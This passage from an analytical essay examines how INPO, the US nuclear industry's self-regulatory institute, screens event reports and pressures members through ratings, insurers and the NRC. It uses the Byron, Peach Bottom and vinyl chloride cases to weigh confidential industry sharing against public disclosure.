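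A screener can also discard the wrong report, so INPO sent every report marked "not significant" to a second, independent reviewer and dropped it only if both agreed. It estimated that 3 to 4 percent of events reached the next stage, which works out at 150 to 200 a year. There, analysts investigated each event in detail, checked whether a manufacturer or the NRC was already dealing with it, and worked out what other plants should do. Some events still led to no recommendation.

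That volume is small enough for a busy person to read. Three Mile Island already had unread reports, and sending more would only have added to them. INPO recommended that each utility route its reports directly to the person in charge of its operating-experience programme.

The reports INPO sets aside still have some use. A minor fault can become important when it turns up at several plants, so INPO keeps every report and looks for trends, helped by software that now tags each incoming event by keyword. Stations can also search the entries themselves. In one case INPO described, a station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which could have disabled it. Other stations read the entry and inspected their own generators before any of them failed.

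INPO's 2025 chapter does not give the number of events INPO now receives or the share that lead to a report. It identifies each event report by year and number, and one from 2014 is number 20. If the numbers run in sequence, INPO probably issues dozens of reports a year rather than hundreds.

### Grading the reports

Under SEE-IN, INPO first posted a short notice of a significant event on the network, so that utilities could react and correct mistakes while the analysis continued. If the analysis showed that action was needed, INPO issued a Significant Operating Experience Report, which summarised the event, explained why it mattered and made recommendations. The report's colour showed how urgent INPO thought it was: red for immediate attention, yellow for prompt and green for normal. Each utility decided for itself whether the recommendations applied to its plants.

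INPO now issues INPO Event Reports at four levels, and the top two leave utilities less choice.

| Level | What the report contains | What a member must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critically important issue or a worsening trend | Comply; the recommendations become an industry standard |
| 2 | Recommendations on a concern that affects many plants and matters for safety or reliability | Comply, as for Level 1 |
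| 3 | Notice of an important event and its lessons, without recommendations | Review it and act as appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a trend in equipment faults, human error or other issues, without recommendations | Review it and act as appropriate |

"Comply" leaves some room for judgment, because INPO also describes the duty as evaluating the recommendations and taking appropriate action. Reactors differ, and a measure that protects one design may be useless or harmful in another.

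### Byron, January 2012

A nuclear plant receives outside power over three conductors, called phases, and its large motors need all three. On 30 January 2012, a porcelain insulator broke in the switchyard at Byron, an Exelon plant in Illinois, and Unit 2 lost one phase of its outside power. The reactor shut down automatically. Emergency diesel generators should have started and powered the safety equipment, but they did not start.

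Exelon explained the reason to the NRC in a March presentation, *Byron Station Single Phase Failure* (2012). With one phase broken, the voltage between it and each of the others fell to about 59 percent of normal, while the voltage between the two intact phases stayed at 101 percent. The protective relays would start the diesels only if two of them detected low voltage, and the reading across the intact pair was normal. The control room operators had to find the fault themselves. They took eight minutes and then switched the power supply by hand, according to an NRC article that Kearney (2016) reposted.

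The NRC took the event seriously as an accident precursor. Its *Transmittal of Final Byron Station Unit 2 Accident Sequence Precursor Analysis* gives a preliminary estimate of more than 1 in 10,000 for the chance that such an event would lead to core damage.

Exelon voluntarily reported the design flaw four days after the event, and a notice from the NRC (2012) lists both Byron and its sister plant, Braidwood, as affected. By 22 March, less than eight weeks after the insulator broke, INPO had briefed the industry in a webcast, issued a Level 2 report based partly on Exelon's input, and arranged an April workshop where engineers from different companies would compare solutions. The NRC had also sent out an information notice.

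They needed the workshop because nobody had a solution to copy. Exelon asked around the industry and found no design that would detect a lost phase and disconnect the supply automatically, so its engineers evaluated more than thirty possibilities. The device also had to avoid cutting off a healthy supply by mistake. In the meantime, Exelon changed alarms where necessary and took steps to help operators recognise the problem faster.

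Fixing the weakness took far longer than warning other plants about it. In July 2012 the NRC sent all plant owners a bulletin that gave them up to 90 days to report whether their plants had the same weakness, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Seven* recounts. Almost all did. According to Kearney's article, Seabrook, in New Hampshire, was the only American reactor where an open phase could not happen. In October 2013 the industry's chief nuclear officers formally committed every operator to a plan and schedule for dealing with the problem, according to a letter from the NRC. The NRC closed the matter in March 2023, eleven years after the event, once it had evaluated and inspected what the plants had done.

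INPO's chain therefore spread the warning quickly, but it is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves for the repair, because the regulator, which had legal powers, was pressing for the same thing. Beaver Valley, a plant in Pennsylvania, had already discovered an open phase in 2007. According to an NRC notice (2012), the plant's routine checks had failed to detect it because in a lightly loaded line the two working phases can induce a voltage in the broken one. Beaver Valley reported this to the NRC in January 2008. Four years later, Byron's relays still could not reliably detect a lost phase, and no plant that Exelon consulted had a design that could. The system spread the lesson much better after the Byron event, in which a reactor shut down and its diesels failed to start, than after the Beaver Valley event, which did no harm.

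### Checking that plants have acted

A utility can also read a warning and respond badly, as Metropolitan Edison did with its misleading indicator light. To catch this kind of failure, the teams INPO sends to evaluate plants check whether the station's response to Level 1 and Level 2 recommendations has worked.

INPO visits each plant about every two years. A full peer review brings a team of roughly 18 to 25 people, including staff from other operators. INPO conducts these reviews under WANO's name and runs WANO's Atlanta centre. The reviews cover operations, maintenance, engineering, training and several other areas, and the team watches control room crews handle simulated emergencies. A smaller visit follows two years later with a basic team of four, and INPO adds people if it has concerns about the plant. This concentrates effort on known problems, but plants with a good record are examined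 less thoroughly.

If a team finds a large enough gap between a plant's performance and the industry's standards, it writes an "area for improvement", a formal statement of the gap and its causes. According to INPO's 2007 account, the final report included the utility's reply and the corrections it promised, and later teams checked whether the corrections had worked. Each problem therefore has someone responsible for it and a date for follow-up, which comes close to what the Kemeny Commission meant by "closure".

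INPO described a recent evaluation in which a team checking a station's response to a report on transformers found a fault that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. INPO did not name the station, so outsiders cannot verify the account.

Some recommendations are much harder to verify. In 2002 Davis-Besse again prompted a warning, this time because of damage to the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture as well as the physical damage. It asked every station to discuss the case with all its managers and supervisors, to assess its own respect for nuclear safety periodically, and to pursue any abnormal condition that nobody could readily explain. Every American station carried out the recommendations, according to INPO, and its teams reviewed what each had done. A team can confirm that a discussion took place much more easily than it can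 tell whether the discussion made a supervisor more willing to shut down a reactor.

A plant can deteriorate unnoticed in the two years between visits, so since 2014 INPO has also followed performance data during that time. Each monitoring leader watches about six stations for early signs of decline and sends station managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO sorts stations into Monitoring, Augmented Monitoring and Full Monitoring, and places some of those in Full Monitoring in a fourth category, Special Focus. A station in Monitoring gets only routine contact, while one in Full Monitoring generally needs a recovery plan with outside help. Place told Gallier that just under 70 percent of stations were in Monitoring, and that INPO wanted 90 percent there by 2030. That target could tempt INPO to sort stations generously, though its staff also have good reason to avoid being surprised by an accident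 at a station they had rated highly.

### Putting lessons into training

A control room crew has no time to look up an event report while alarms are sounding, so they must have already learned its lesson in training. The operators at Three Mile Island had received very little training of this kind.

The NRC now requires utilities to build operating experience into their training, and INPO runs a system for accrediting the training programmes. INPO staff and people from other utilities evaluate each programme, but an independent National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether to accredit it. Five members sit on each case, three from outside the utilities. Accreditation lasts six years, and the board can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. In 2006 it renewed 148 of the 160 programmes it considered and put the other 12, at two stations, on probation for six months.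 Both stations improved their training and won renewal.

INPO also writes short "just-in-time" briefings for workers about to start a particular job, describing the problems other plants have had with it. Maintenance crews get the information on the day they can use it, so they don't have to remember a report from years before.

### INPO's own explanation

INPO credits its effectiveness to six characteristics. The first is the personal involvement of its members' chief executives, and the second is a constant focus on nuclear safety, with standards that go beyond legal compliance. The third is broad support from the industry, whose companies help write the standards, accept intrusive inspections and lend their staff. INPO also lists accountability, by which it means that evaluations show which plants are weak, prompt pressure from other utilities and affect insurance rates. The other two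 are independence in judging its members and confidentiality, without which it thinks plant staff would not speak frankly.

This is INPO's account of its own success, and it offers no comparison with a similar body that lacked one of the six factors. The factors are still plausible, and several match the steps of the reporting chain. Inspections by other operators' staff would be impossible without broad support, and plants would probably write less candid reports if they expected newspapers to publish them. The claim of independence is harder to accept, because the board consists of the member utilities' chief executives and INPO's own, and the utilities pay most of the budget. INPO also has a council of outsiders, but it can only advise.

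The list also leaves out the NRC. In 1982, federal rules required most of the reports that INPO screened, and also required each utility to have a procedure for using what INPO sent back.

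## Why members comply: peers, insurers and the regulator

INPO cannot fine a member or order it to shut a reactor, and in the early years some members did not respond to its findings. James Ellis admitted this in his 2010 testimony, which Stoneturn Consultants reprint. After about five years of inspections, INPO asked a group of senior executives to review its work. The group, led by Lee Sillin, a former chairman of Northeast Utilities, recommended blunter reports and a numerical rating for each plant. The ratings gave other utilities, the industry's insurer and the NRC a clearer idea of which members were falling behind.

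### Ratings and the chief executives' conference

In the 1980s the lowest rating on INPO's scale was 5. INPO briefs the utility's chief executive in person on each evaluation, in front of the managers responsible for the plant. Every chief executive also attends INPO's annual conference, where its staff discuss recent events and the ratings. The full reports are confidential, but an executive whose plant has done badly has to sit among executives whose plants have done well. Stoneturn, summarising Rees, call this "management by embarrassment".

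The head of a large utility may know little about reactors and rely on the company's nuclear managers for information about them. INPO's rating gives a second opinion, which is harder to dismiss because it compares the plant with others. If a plant's managers resist a recommendation, INPO can take it to the chief executive, and if the chief executive resists, to the directors. Ellis thought peer pressure was perhaps INPO's most effective tool. He said that several times in its first 15 years, INPO had pressed operators into shutting a plant, or delaying its start, until they dealt with a safety problem.

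Most of INPO's board members are chief executives it may need to embarrass, which could make it reluctant to do so. Rees found that the board rarely overruled the staff. This is only partly reassuring, because the staff may not propose actions they expect the board to reject.

### What the insurer adds

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) covers damage to a utility's plant and the cost of replacement power during a long outage. The utilities own it, so they share the cost when one of them makes a large claim. According to Ellis, NEIL insures only members of INPO and takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums.

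The membership rule, which makes it hard for a utility to resign from INPO, probably matters more than the premiums. Jack Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, thinks an American plant outside INPO would be nearly impossible to insure. Ellis did not say how much a bad rating adds to the premium, so it is hard to tell whether a utility would run a reactor differently to avoid the increase.

Trout suggests that a mutual such as NEIL, which its policyholders own, polices them better than a commercial insurer would. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers founded in 1956, already insured operators against claims from the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout accepts that the pool makes a meaningful effort to monitor its policyholders. But INPO, NEIL and a stricter NRC all arrived at about the same time, so it is hard to tell from the industry's record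 since then which kind of insurer works better.

### What the NRC adds

The NRC can shut down a reactor, and some of its practices give utilities a reason to comply with INPO. It accepts INPO's accreditation as a way to meet its own training requirements, so a utility that lost accreditation would have to defend its training to the NRC. NRC staff also read INPO's plant assessments to check for anything they missed themselves, so a manager who disregards an INPO finding may later have to explain why to a federal inspector.

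This reliance on INPO grew in the 1980s. In 1982 the NRC commissioned research on how to judge whether a utility was well managed, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). Demands for statistical proof blocked any standard, the industry resisted intrusive inspections of its management, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO. *Is self-regulation possible?* (1982) also gave a principled reason for regulatory restraint, arguing that increasingly detailed rules were shifting responsibility for safety from the utilities to the NRC.

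Deference gave the utilities something to protect. If INPO failed to deal with bad management, the NRC could take the job back.

### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, Pennsylvania. The fullest account of what went wrong there is a letter that Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of the company's directors on 11 January 1988. Austin (1988), the company's president and chief operating officer, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

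INPO first found clear signs of decline in December 1984. Its team told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that managers were unwilling to confront poor work, partly because they expected their superiors to overrule them. INPO returned early, in December 1985, and put the plant in category 5. Pate wrote to Everett that "standards of performance at the station are unacceptably low". At the meeting that followed, the company's managers were so defensive that INPO sent another letter about it.

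In March 1986 operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods. Pate met Everett and Austin privately in Philadelphia the next month and complained that the company had not trained its operators on similar earlier events at other plants. INPO's reporting system was supposed to prevent this failure.

The NRC was also pressing the company. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for violations that included errors by four licensed operators, and in November the NRC's chairman met Everett privately. By then INPO had inspected again, found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

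In late 1986 the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the control room crews more professional. They found operators behaving badly and told the company's management, without result, so they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors because of reports that operators were sleeping on duty. Chairman Lando Zech later told an NRC meeting that the order followed evidence of "pervasive inattentiveness" in the control room and management's failure to correct it. Witnesses in the company's investigation described video games, rubber-band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

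At Everett's request, INPO formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. The company submitted its recovery plan to the NRC in August without properly consulting the panel. Pate told the directors' committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to allow a restart, but that head office had not changed its approach and the improvements were unlikely to last.

Philadelphia Electric blamed the plant. In September Austin told Pate that an outside consultant had found no problem in the corporate organisation. The next day the consultant's president told Pate the opposite, and said he had told the company so weeks before. The company still blamed the plant in its account to the NRC's commissioners on 14 September, and they rejected it. INPO inspected the plant again that month and put it back in category 5. When its team presented the results in October, Everett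 asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

INPO also had trouble getting information from the company, which in December refused to let it read the internal investigation. Pate phoned Austin and insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to know the facts. After a long argument, Austin let one INPO manager read the files at head office. The files showed that the misconduct was more widespread than the company had admitted to INPO or the panel.

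In his January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He wrote that operators, supervisors and the plant manager had lost their positions but apparently nobody at head office had, and that the reorganisation had mostly given the same managers new titles. He asked that every director receive a copy of the letter, and that the company give copies to NEIL, the utilities that owned shares in Peach Bottom and the NRC's most senior officials.

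Austin sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, saying it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, and Everett retired on 13 April, according to a chronology that the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert compiled largely from newspapers. That August the NRC proposed fining Philadelphia Electric $1.25 million, the agency's largest fine ever for a utility (NRC 1988), and fining 33 operators $500 to $1,000 each. The three co-owners had already sued the company for their losses.

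Under a new chief executive and a new head of nuclear operations, the company retrained its crews and changed their shifts. It also planned less comfortable chairs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *The Nation* (1989). The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. Press estimates from that year of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $250 million to $300 million, so the record fine was at most half a percent of the total.

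### Who forced the change?

Rees presents Peach Bottom as a case in which INPO got a member's managers replaced. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the firing of the two executives by "leaking" damning information to the NRC. The documents support the claim that INPO pushed for changes at the top, but not the claim of a leak. Pate openly asked the company to give the NRC his letter, and the company did.

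The letter probably hastened the departures. Three Mile Island Alert's chronology links both to INPO's criticism, and Ellis testified that INPO's escalating concerns had once led a board to change its company's leadership, though he did not name the company. But the directors had other reasons to act. The reactors had been shut for nine months when Pate wrote, replacement power was costing about $5 million a month, and the governor of Pennsylvania was asking for public hearings.

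INPO identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. It had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the NRC's order. The General Electric engineers exposed the sleeping, which INPO's inspectors had missed. The insurer, NEIL, had even less visible effect. It had arranged in November 1984, as a condition of insurance, to receive INPO's evaluations of the company's reactors, but Pate's chronology lists no action by NEIL in the years that followed.

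The shutdown order made it very expensive for the directors to leave things as they were. INPO then told them that head office was at fault, which gave them an authoritative reason to distrust what their executives were saying. Without the shutdown, a third bad report would probably have had no more effect than the first two.

Lochbaum (2008) criticizes INPO's enforcement more broadly. INPO's standards are stricter than the NRC's, so a plant that falls below the NRC's must already have fallen below INPO's. Lochbaum argues that if INPO's pressure worked, companies would correct the decline before the NRC had to step in, and plants such as Davis-Besse and D. C. Cook, in Michigan, would not have needed outages of more than a year. The argument is sound for those plants, but Lochbaum counts only the failures, and the public may never hear about it when INPO quietly persuades a company to improve.

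### What shared liability did not do

The law also gives operators a financial stake in one another's accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits a reactor owner's liability to the public after an accident and requires insurance to cover it. The owner of each site now buys $500 million of private cover, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If claims exceed that amount, every operator in the country has to contribute, whoever caused the accident. The total available is more than $16 billion, or roughly $165 million for each of the country's 90-odd reactors. Operators pay these contributions only after an accident, so insurers call them retrospective premiums.

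Congress added this shared layer in 1975. Reddy argues in a short essay on AI insurance that INPO emerged partly because operators recognised they could have to pay for someone else's negligence. Devanney makes a similar case, but thinks operators realised this only "belatedly", after Three Mile Island.

Trout, whose article proposes compulsory insurance for AI developers, emphasises that operators had shared liability since 1975 but created no mutual insurer or effective self-regulatory body until they had been through a major accident and begun paying premiums in advance.

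This is slightly wrong about the mutual, because utilities decided in 1972 to form one, Nuclear Mutual Limited, to insure their plants against damage, but it led to nothing like INPO. The shared liability was also newer than the date of the law suggests, since the master policy in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I* began on 1 August 1977, less than twenty months before the accident.

Even so, the policy was in force when the relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse that September. Every operator in the country then had a legal stake in TMI-2's crew learning about the failure, yet word of it did not reach them.

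The sums involved help to explain why. In 1979 the shared layer could cost an operator at most $5 million per reactor for each accident. The average fall in share price that Bowen and colleagues measured after Three Mile Island would take $40 million off the value of a $1 billion utility. The layer also covers only harm to the public, and so little radiation escaped from TMI-2 that claims were never large enough to draw on it. The accident that frightened the utilities into creating INPO therefore cost the other operators nothing under Price-Anderson. Any charges would have fallen on operators, not on the manufacturer whose engineers understood the fault.

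A small liability, payable only after an improbable accident, did not lead companies to police each other, though a much larger one might have. But liability alone does not provide inspectors or give one company the right to examine another's plant. In 1978, an operator worried about its neighbour's reactor had no good way to find out how well the neighbour ran it, and could complain only to the NRC.

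Trout thinks that paying in advance is what matters. Premiums plausibly keep members attentive, because they come due every year and can rise after a bad inspection. But they do not explain why INPO began. The utilities set it up within months of the accident, at about the same time as their new insurance scheme, so they had little or no experience of the scheme's premiums.

### Fear of regulation or professional norms

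Many scholars think that industries police themselves to keep the government from doing it. Lenox calls the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on firms. According to Trout, Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue in *Industry self-regulation* that self-regulation lasts only if the threat of stricter government rules continues. Otherwise, the promises an industry makes after a disaster will weaken as the memory fades.

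American utilities had good reason to fear the NRC. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* cites a 1995 economic study which found that, after the accident, existing plants lost more than 90 percent of the profits their owners could have expected.

The rival explanation is the shared morality that Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other*. The two explanations are compatible to some extent, since a company can respond to both morality and external pressure. The 1997 article, which Rees co-wrote, discusses external pressure as well as "industrial morality".

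Peach Bottom gives some evidence that norms matter. Pate told the directors that the recovery plan was not good enough, even though the NRC seemed likely to accept it, which suggests that INPO wanted more than to keep the regulator satisfied. In his January letter he criticised the company for adding layers of outside oversight, and wrote that it was using what it thought the NRC wanted as "a crutch". He wanted managers who would take responsibility themselves. Self-interest could explain some of this, since another scandal at Peach Bottom would have hurt every utility, but Pate's complaints went well beyond what the NRC required. However, Everett and Austin had heard those complaints for more than two years before the shutdown, and professional disapproval had not moved them enough.

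Critics of the NRC doubted that it was much of a threat. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, reported that since 1984 the agency had closed 33 of 62 high-priority safety issues without requiring operators to do anything. INPO introduced its ratings and toughened its reports in the same period, which suggests that fear of new rules was not the only reason members complied. But POGO's count does not show how many of those issues deserved a new rule, and an agency that is slow to write rules can still close a plant. Utilities may also have feared what Congress would do after another accident more than they feared the NRC as it was.

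Evidence from outside the nuclear industry supports Gunningham and Rees. The Oil Spill Commission, the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes two cases in which the government left risks to voluntary programmes. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash after political opposition blocked regulation. In 2008 a dam holding ash in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons.

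The Tennessee Valley Authority owned the dam. It also ran nuclear reactors and was a member of INPO, but whatever its nuclear staff had learned about preventing accidents did not protect the people living below the ash. The comparison is imperfect because the coal ash plan had no inspectors or insurer like INPO's, and no strong regulator.

Norms probably explain much of what INPO demands and why its staff persist when a member resists. The NRC deters members from resisting. Ellis seems to have seen the limits of INPO's own influence. Ellis's slides for a later talk at Stanford describe self-regulation as "not perfect and not sufficient". Nobody knows whether INPO could last without a regulator behind it, because it has never had to, though the NRC's changes in 2026 may provide some evidence.

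## Confidential sharing and what it keeps from the public

INPO's reports go to its member utilities, to the insurer NEIL and, under certain conditions, to the NRC. People who live near a reactor cannot read them. This is confidential sharing: firms tell one another about hazards on the understanding that nobody will publish the information. Concealment means hiding a hazard from the people exposed to it, or from the authority responsible for protecting them. An arrangement can involve both. In the early 1970s, rival chemical companies shared evidence that vinyl chloride, the gas from which they made PVC plastic, caused cancer in animals. They agreed to keep the evidence secret, and their workers continued to breathe the gas.

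### The argument for keeping reports private

INPO counts confidentiality among the six characteristics that it thinks make it effective. The argument runs like this:

1. Plant staff speak frankly only if nobody can use their reports against them.
2. Frank reports prevent accidents.
3. Therefore the reports should stay private.

INPO officials made a fuller case for confidentiality to Congress's auditors, as recorded in the General Accounting Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They said that publication would make staff less open and put utilities on the defensive. A utility worried about its finances and reputation, they said, might aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. INPO also thought that publishing a list of shortfalls would do more harm than good, because it measures plants against standards of excellence.

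The claim about frankness is too strong, because staff talk to INPO's inspectors even though a bad evaluation embarrasses managers and can affect the utility's insurance premiums. More plausibly, people become more guarded as the consequences grow, and a lawsuit or a headline worries them more than an awkward meeting does.

Even this weaker claim has little direct evidence behind it. Philadelphia Electric was not open with INPO about Peach Bottom, despite confidentiality. In January 1993, INPO found that the Davis-Besse plant had reported many equipment failures late to INPO's own database and had left others out. The finding leaked, and a review that NRC chairman Ivan Selin sent to a senator in 1994 confirmed it. On the other side, POGO describes how a senior manager at Vogtle, a plant in Georgia, gave the NRC misleading test results for its emergency diesel generators a month after a dangerous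 loss of power in 1990. POGO saw this as a reason to distrust the industry, but it also fits INPO's view that people become defensive when facing a regulator.

An operator's admission that the crew misread an instrument may be the most useful part of a report, and the part a lawyer would most want to remove. Frank reports help prevent accidents, but only if people use them. The same evaluation of Davis-Besse found that many of the technicians responsible for radiation safety did not know the lessons of a 1985 INPO report on excessive exposures.

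The conclusion also depends on privacy preventing more accidents than publicity would. Publicity can make plants safer too, because neighbours and journalists who know about a problem can press the utility or the NRC to fix it. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The argument doesn't justify keeping everything private either, since a utility can publish that a pump failed, and when, without publishing what the operators said about one another afterwards.

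### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group within Ralph Nader's organisation Public Citizen, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the NRC for a series of INPO's SEE-IN reports. The Act gives anyone a right to a federal agency's records unless an exemption applies. The NRC refused under Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information.

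The courts had been applying a test from a 1974 case about businesses in national parks. Commercial information was confidential if its release would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would cause substantial competitive harm to its supplier. INPO's argument about candour fell under the first half of the test, and the judges asked for proof. The NRC had to show that releasing the reports would make future ones worse. Showing that INPO might stop sending them was not enough, because the NRC had the power to demand such information.

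In 1986, a district court accepted that disclosure would do this kind of harm. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the decision in 1987 and required a detailed factual record of how the harm would occur, according to the Department of Justice's summary. The district court sided with the NRC again in 1990. A second appeals panel reversed that decision too, according to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions* (1991).

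The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, to decide when commercial information held by the government counts as confidential. On 21 August 1992, by seven votes to four, the judges kept the 1974 test for information that a firm must supply, but held that information a firm supplies voluntarily is confidential if the firm would not customarily release it to the public. INPO's reports met this new test, so the NRC could withhold them.

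The Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992) explains the reasoning. When a firm must supply information, the government mainly needs the information to remain reliable, and the firm wants to avoid commercial injury. When a firm volunteers information, the government needs it to keep doing so, and the firm wants to keep private whatever it normally would. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993.

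INPO won because it had always kept its reports private. The full court did not need to decide whether publicity would make plant staff less candid, as INPO argued, though the ruling is sometimes taken as an endorsement of that argument. The two appeals panels that did examine the evidence on candour found it insufficient.

In 2019 the Supreme Court dropped the 1974 test's requirement of substantial competitive harm. The case, Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media, arose after a South Dakota newspaper asked for figures on food-stamp spending at individual shops. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The result did not depend on whether the owner had volunteered the information. INPO's reports appear to meet this standard easily, since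 the NRC has promised in writing to protect them. Under a 2010 agreement between the two, INPO gives the NRC a sworn statement explaining why its submissions should be kept from the public.

### What the NRC may read and what utilities must report

The NRC keeps inspectors at every plant. Since August 1990 its rules have required them to read each INPO evaluation of their plant, compare it with the NRC's own findings and record that they have read it. They must also check that the utility has told the NRC about any significant safety issue INPO found. But they may not keep the evaluation, copy it or use it as the basis for regulatory action.

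Inspectors can read some documents but not keep them, probably because the Freedom of Information Act applies to records in an agency's possession. Under the NRC's 2026 inspection manual, an inspector who photocopies a utility's document or copies it into handwritten notes creates a government record that the public can request.

Utilities must report events such as shutdowns and departures from a plant's technical limits to the NRC, even if they have already told INPO, and the NRC publishes these reports. The public can therefore learn much of what happened at a plant, but not INPO's analysis of it, which is confidential.

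That analysis includes the judgment that a fault could recur at other plants, which is often what matters most to people near them. GAO found that in about a dozen cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants, but dropped it when INPO issued its confidential report. Someone reading the public event reports might have found all three cases without learning that the NRC saw a common problem. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out, and now lists the recommendation as implemented.

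### The critics' case

Critics object that the public has to trust the NRC to read INPO's findings and act on them. In 1990 a congressional subcommittee complained that the NRC had granted the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire a full-power licence without reviewing certain INPO reports on its safety. The NRC replied that the utility already had to report anything serious, but it still introduced the rule that inspectors read every evaluation.

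Secrecy also weakens the hearings at which the public can oppose a licence. The NRC's licensing boards generally consider only the issues that opponents raise, and opponents can't raise a defect they don't know about. A utility must disclose relevant information about an issue already in dispute, but this does not help opponents discover a new one.

In December 1993 Public Citizen published a comparison of leaked INPO reports on 56 nuclear facilities with the NRC's public assessments. It concluded that the NRC's assessments mentioned fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO had found, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*. For instance, INPO listed 35 problems with operators' training and qualifications, and the NRC addressed 13. An NRC spokesman said a longer list was to be expected because INPO's inspections went beyond safety.

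The NRC examined one plant, Davis-Besse, in detail. Public Citizen had counted five INPO findings there and said that the NRC had missed three and contradicted two. In the review that Selin sent to the senator, the NRC concluded that it and INPO broadly agreed about the plant, and that INPO had not thought any of the five findings important enough for its executive summary. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the NRC was overlooking dangers at Davis-Besse. But the NRC also found that a supervisor on its staff who should have read INPO's evaluation had not, and that similar lapses had occurred at other plants.

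POGO's 1996 report is mainly an attack on the NRC's dependence on the industry. It quotes a GAO finding that plant operators, not the NRC, first identified all 16 of the significant events the NRC reported for 1993. POGO also reports that utilities had filed fourteen lawsuits against Westinghouse over cracking tubes in its steam generators, and that many of the settlements sealed important court documents. According to Public Citizen, Westinghouse had gone to great lengths to keep the information from other utilities and the public. This secrecy is more damaging than INPO's confidentiality, which is at least meant to help other plants learn about a fault.

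INPO replies that misuse of its reports will end the candour that makes them useful. The 1993 leak shows why it worries. The leaked reports listed where plants fell short of an ideal standard, but they became a national news story about lax regulation. However, the leak also led to the discovery that NRC supervisors were not reading the reports, which the public had no other way to check.

### The vinyl chloride agreement

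The chemical industry's secrecy did much more harm. The fullest history is *Vinyl chloride*, a chapter by Soffritti, Sass and colleagues in a European Environment Agency volume on early warnings. It relies heavily on company documents that the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner had studied. From 1954 the American limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm), which the industry's trade body, the Manufacturing Chemists Association, had in effect set.

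| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May 1959 | A Dow toxicologist wrote that 500 ppm would injure full-time workers | Dow and B. F. Goodrich |
| 1961 | Dow scientists published animal studies pointing to a limit of about 50 ppm | Anyone who read the journal |
| 1964–66 | A Goodrich doctor found workers whose finger bones were dissolving; manufacturers discussed the disease privately | American and European manufacturers |
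| May 1970 | The Italian doctor P. L. Viola reported tumours in rats breathing 30,000 ppm | Scientists at a cancer congress in Houston |
| November 1972 | European companies told American ones that Cesare Maltoni, in Bologna, had found cancers in animals at 250 ppm | Companies that had agreed to secrecy |
| April 1973 | Maltoni presented early results in Bologna | Scientists at the symposium; regulators apparently did not notice |
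| January 1974 | Goodrich announced that three workers at its Kentucky plant had died of a rare liver cancer | The government, and the public a day later |

The European manufacturers helping to pay for Maltoni's research would share the results with American companies only if those companies promised to keep them "strictly in confidence" until the sponsors agreed to their release. At the November meeting in Washington, an executive from the British company ICI refused to speak until the tables were cleared of note paper.

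This worked as an exchange between rivals. The companies learned of the cancers more than a year before the public and took the results seriously. An Ethyl Corporation memo from February 1973 records that everyone agreed the results showed a cancer risk at around 250 ppm, which was half the legal limit. The memo is included in PBS's *The Documents*, a selection of company papers published with a critical television programme.

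Some companies acted on the information where their own liability was greatest. Vinyl chloride was also used as a propellant in spray cans. A Union Carbide memo that month noted that workers' compensation laws limited what a manufacturer might owe its employees, while a company selling the propellant could be liable to the whole population. By July, Dow and Ethyl had stopped selling it for that use. But according to the association's minutes, members worried that discouraging such sales too insistently might draw "undue and premature attention" to the danger in factories.

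### What the companies told the government

In January 1973 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards, asked the industry for information on vinyl chloride. Soffritti and colleagues write that compliance was mandatory. Complying would conflict with the secrecy agreement. In March the trade association wrote to company executives about a "moral obligation not to withhold" significant information from the government. In May the association planned not to volunteer anything about the European research, but not to deny knowing about it if asked.

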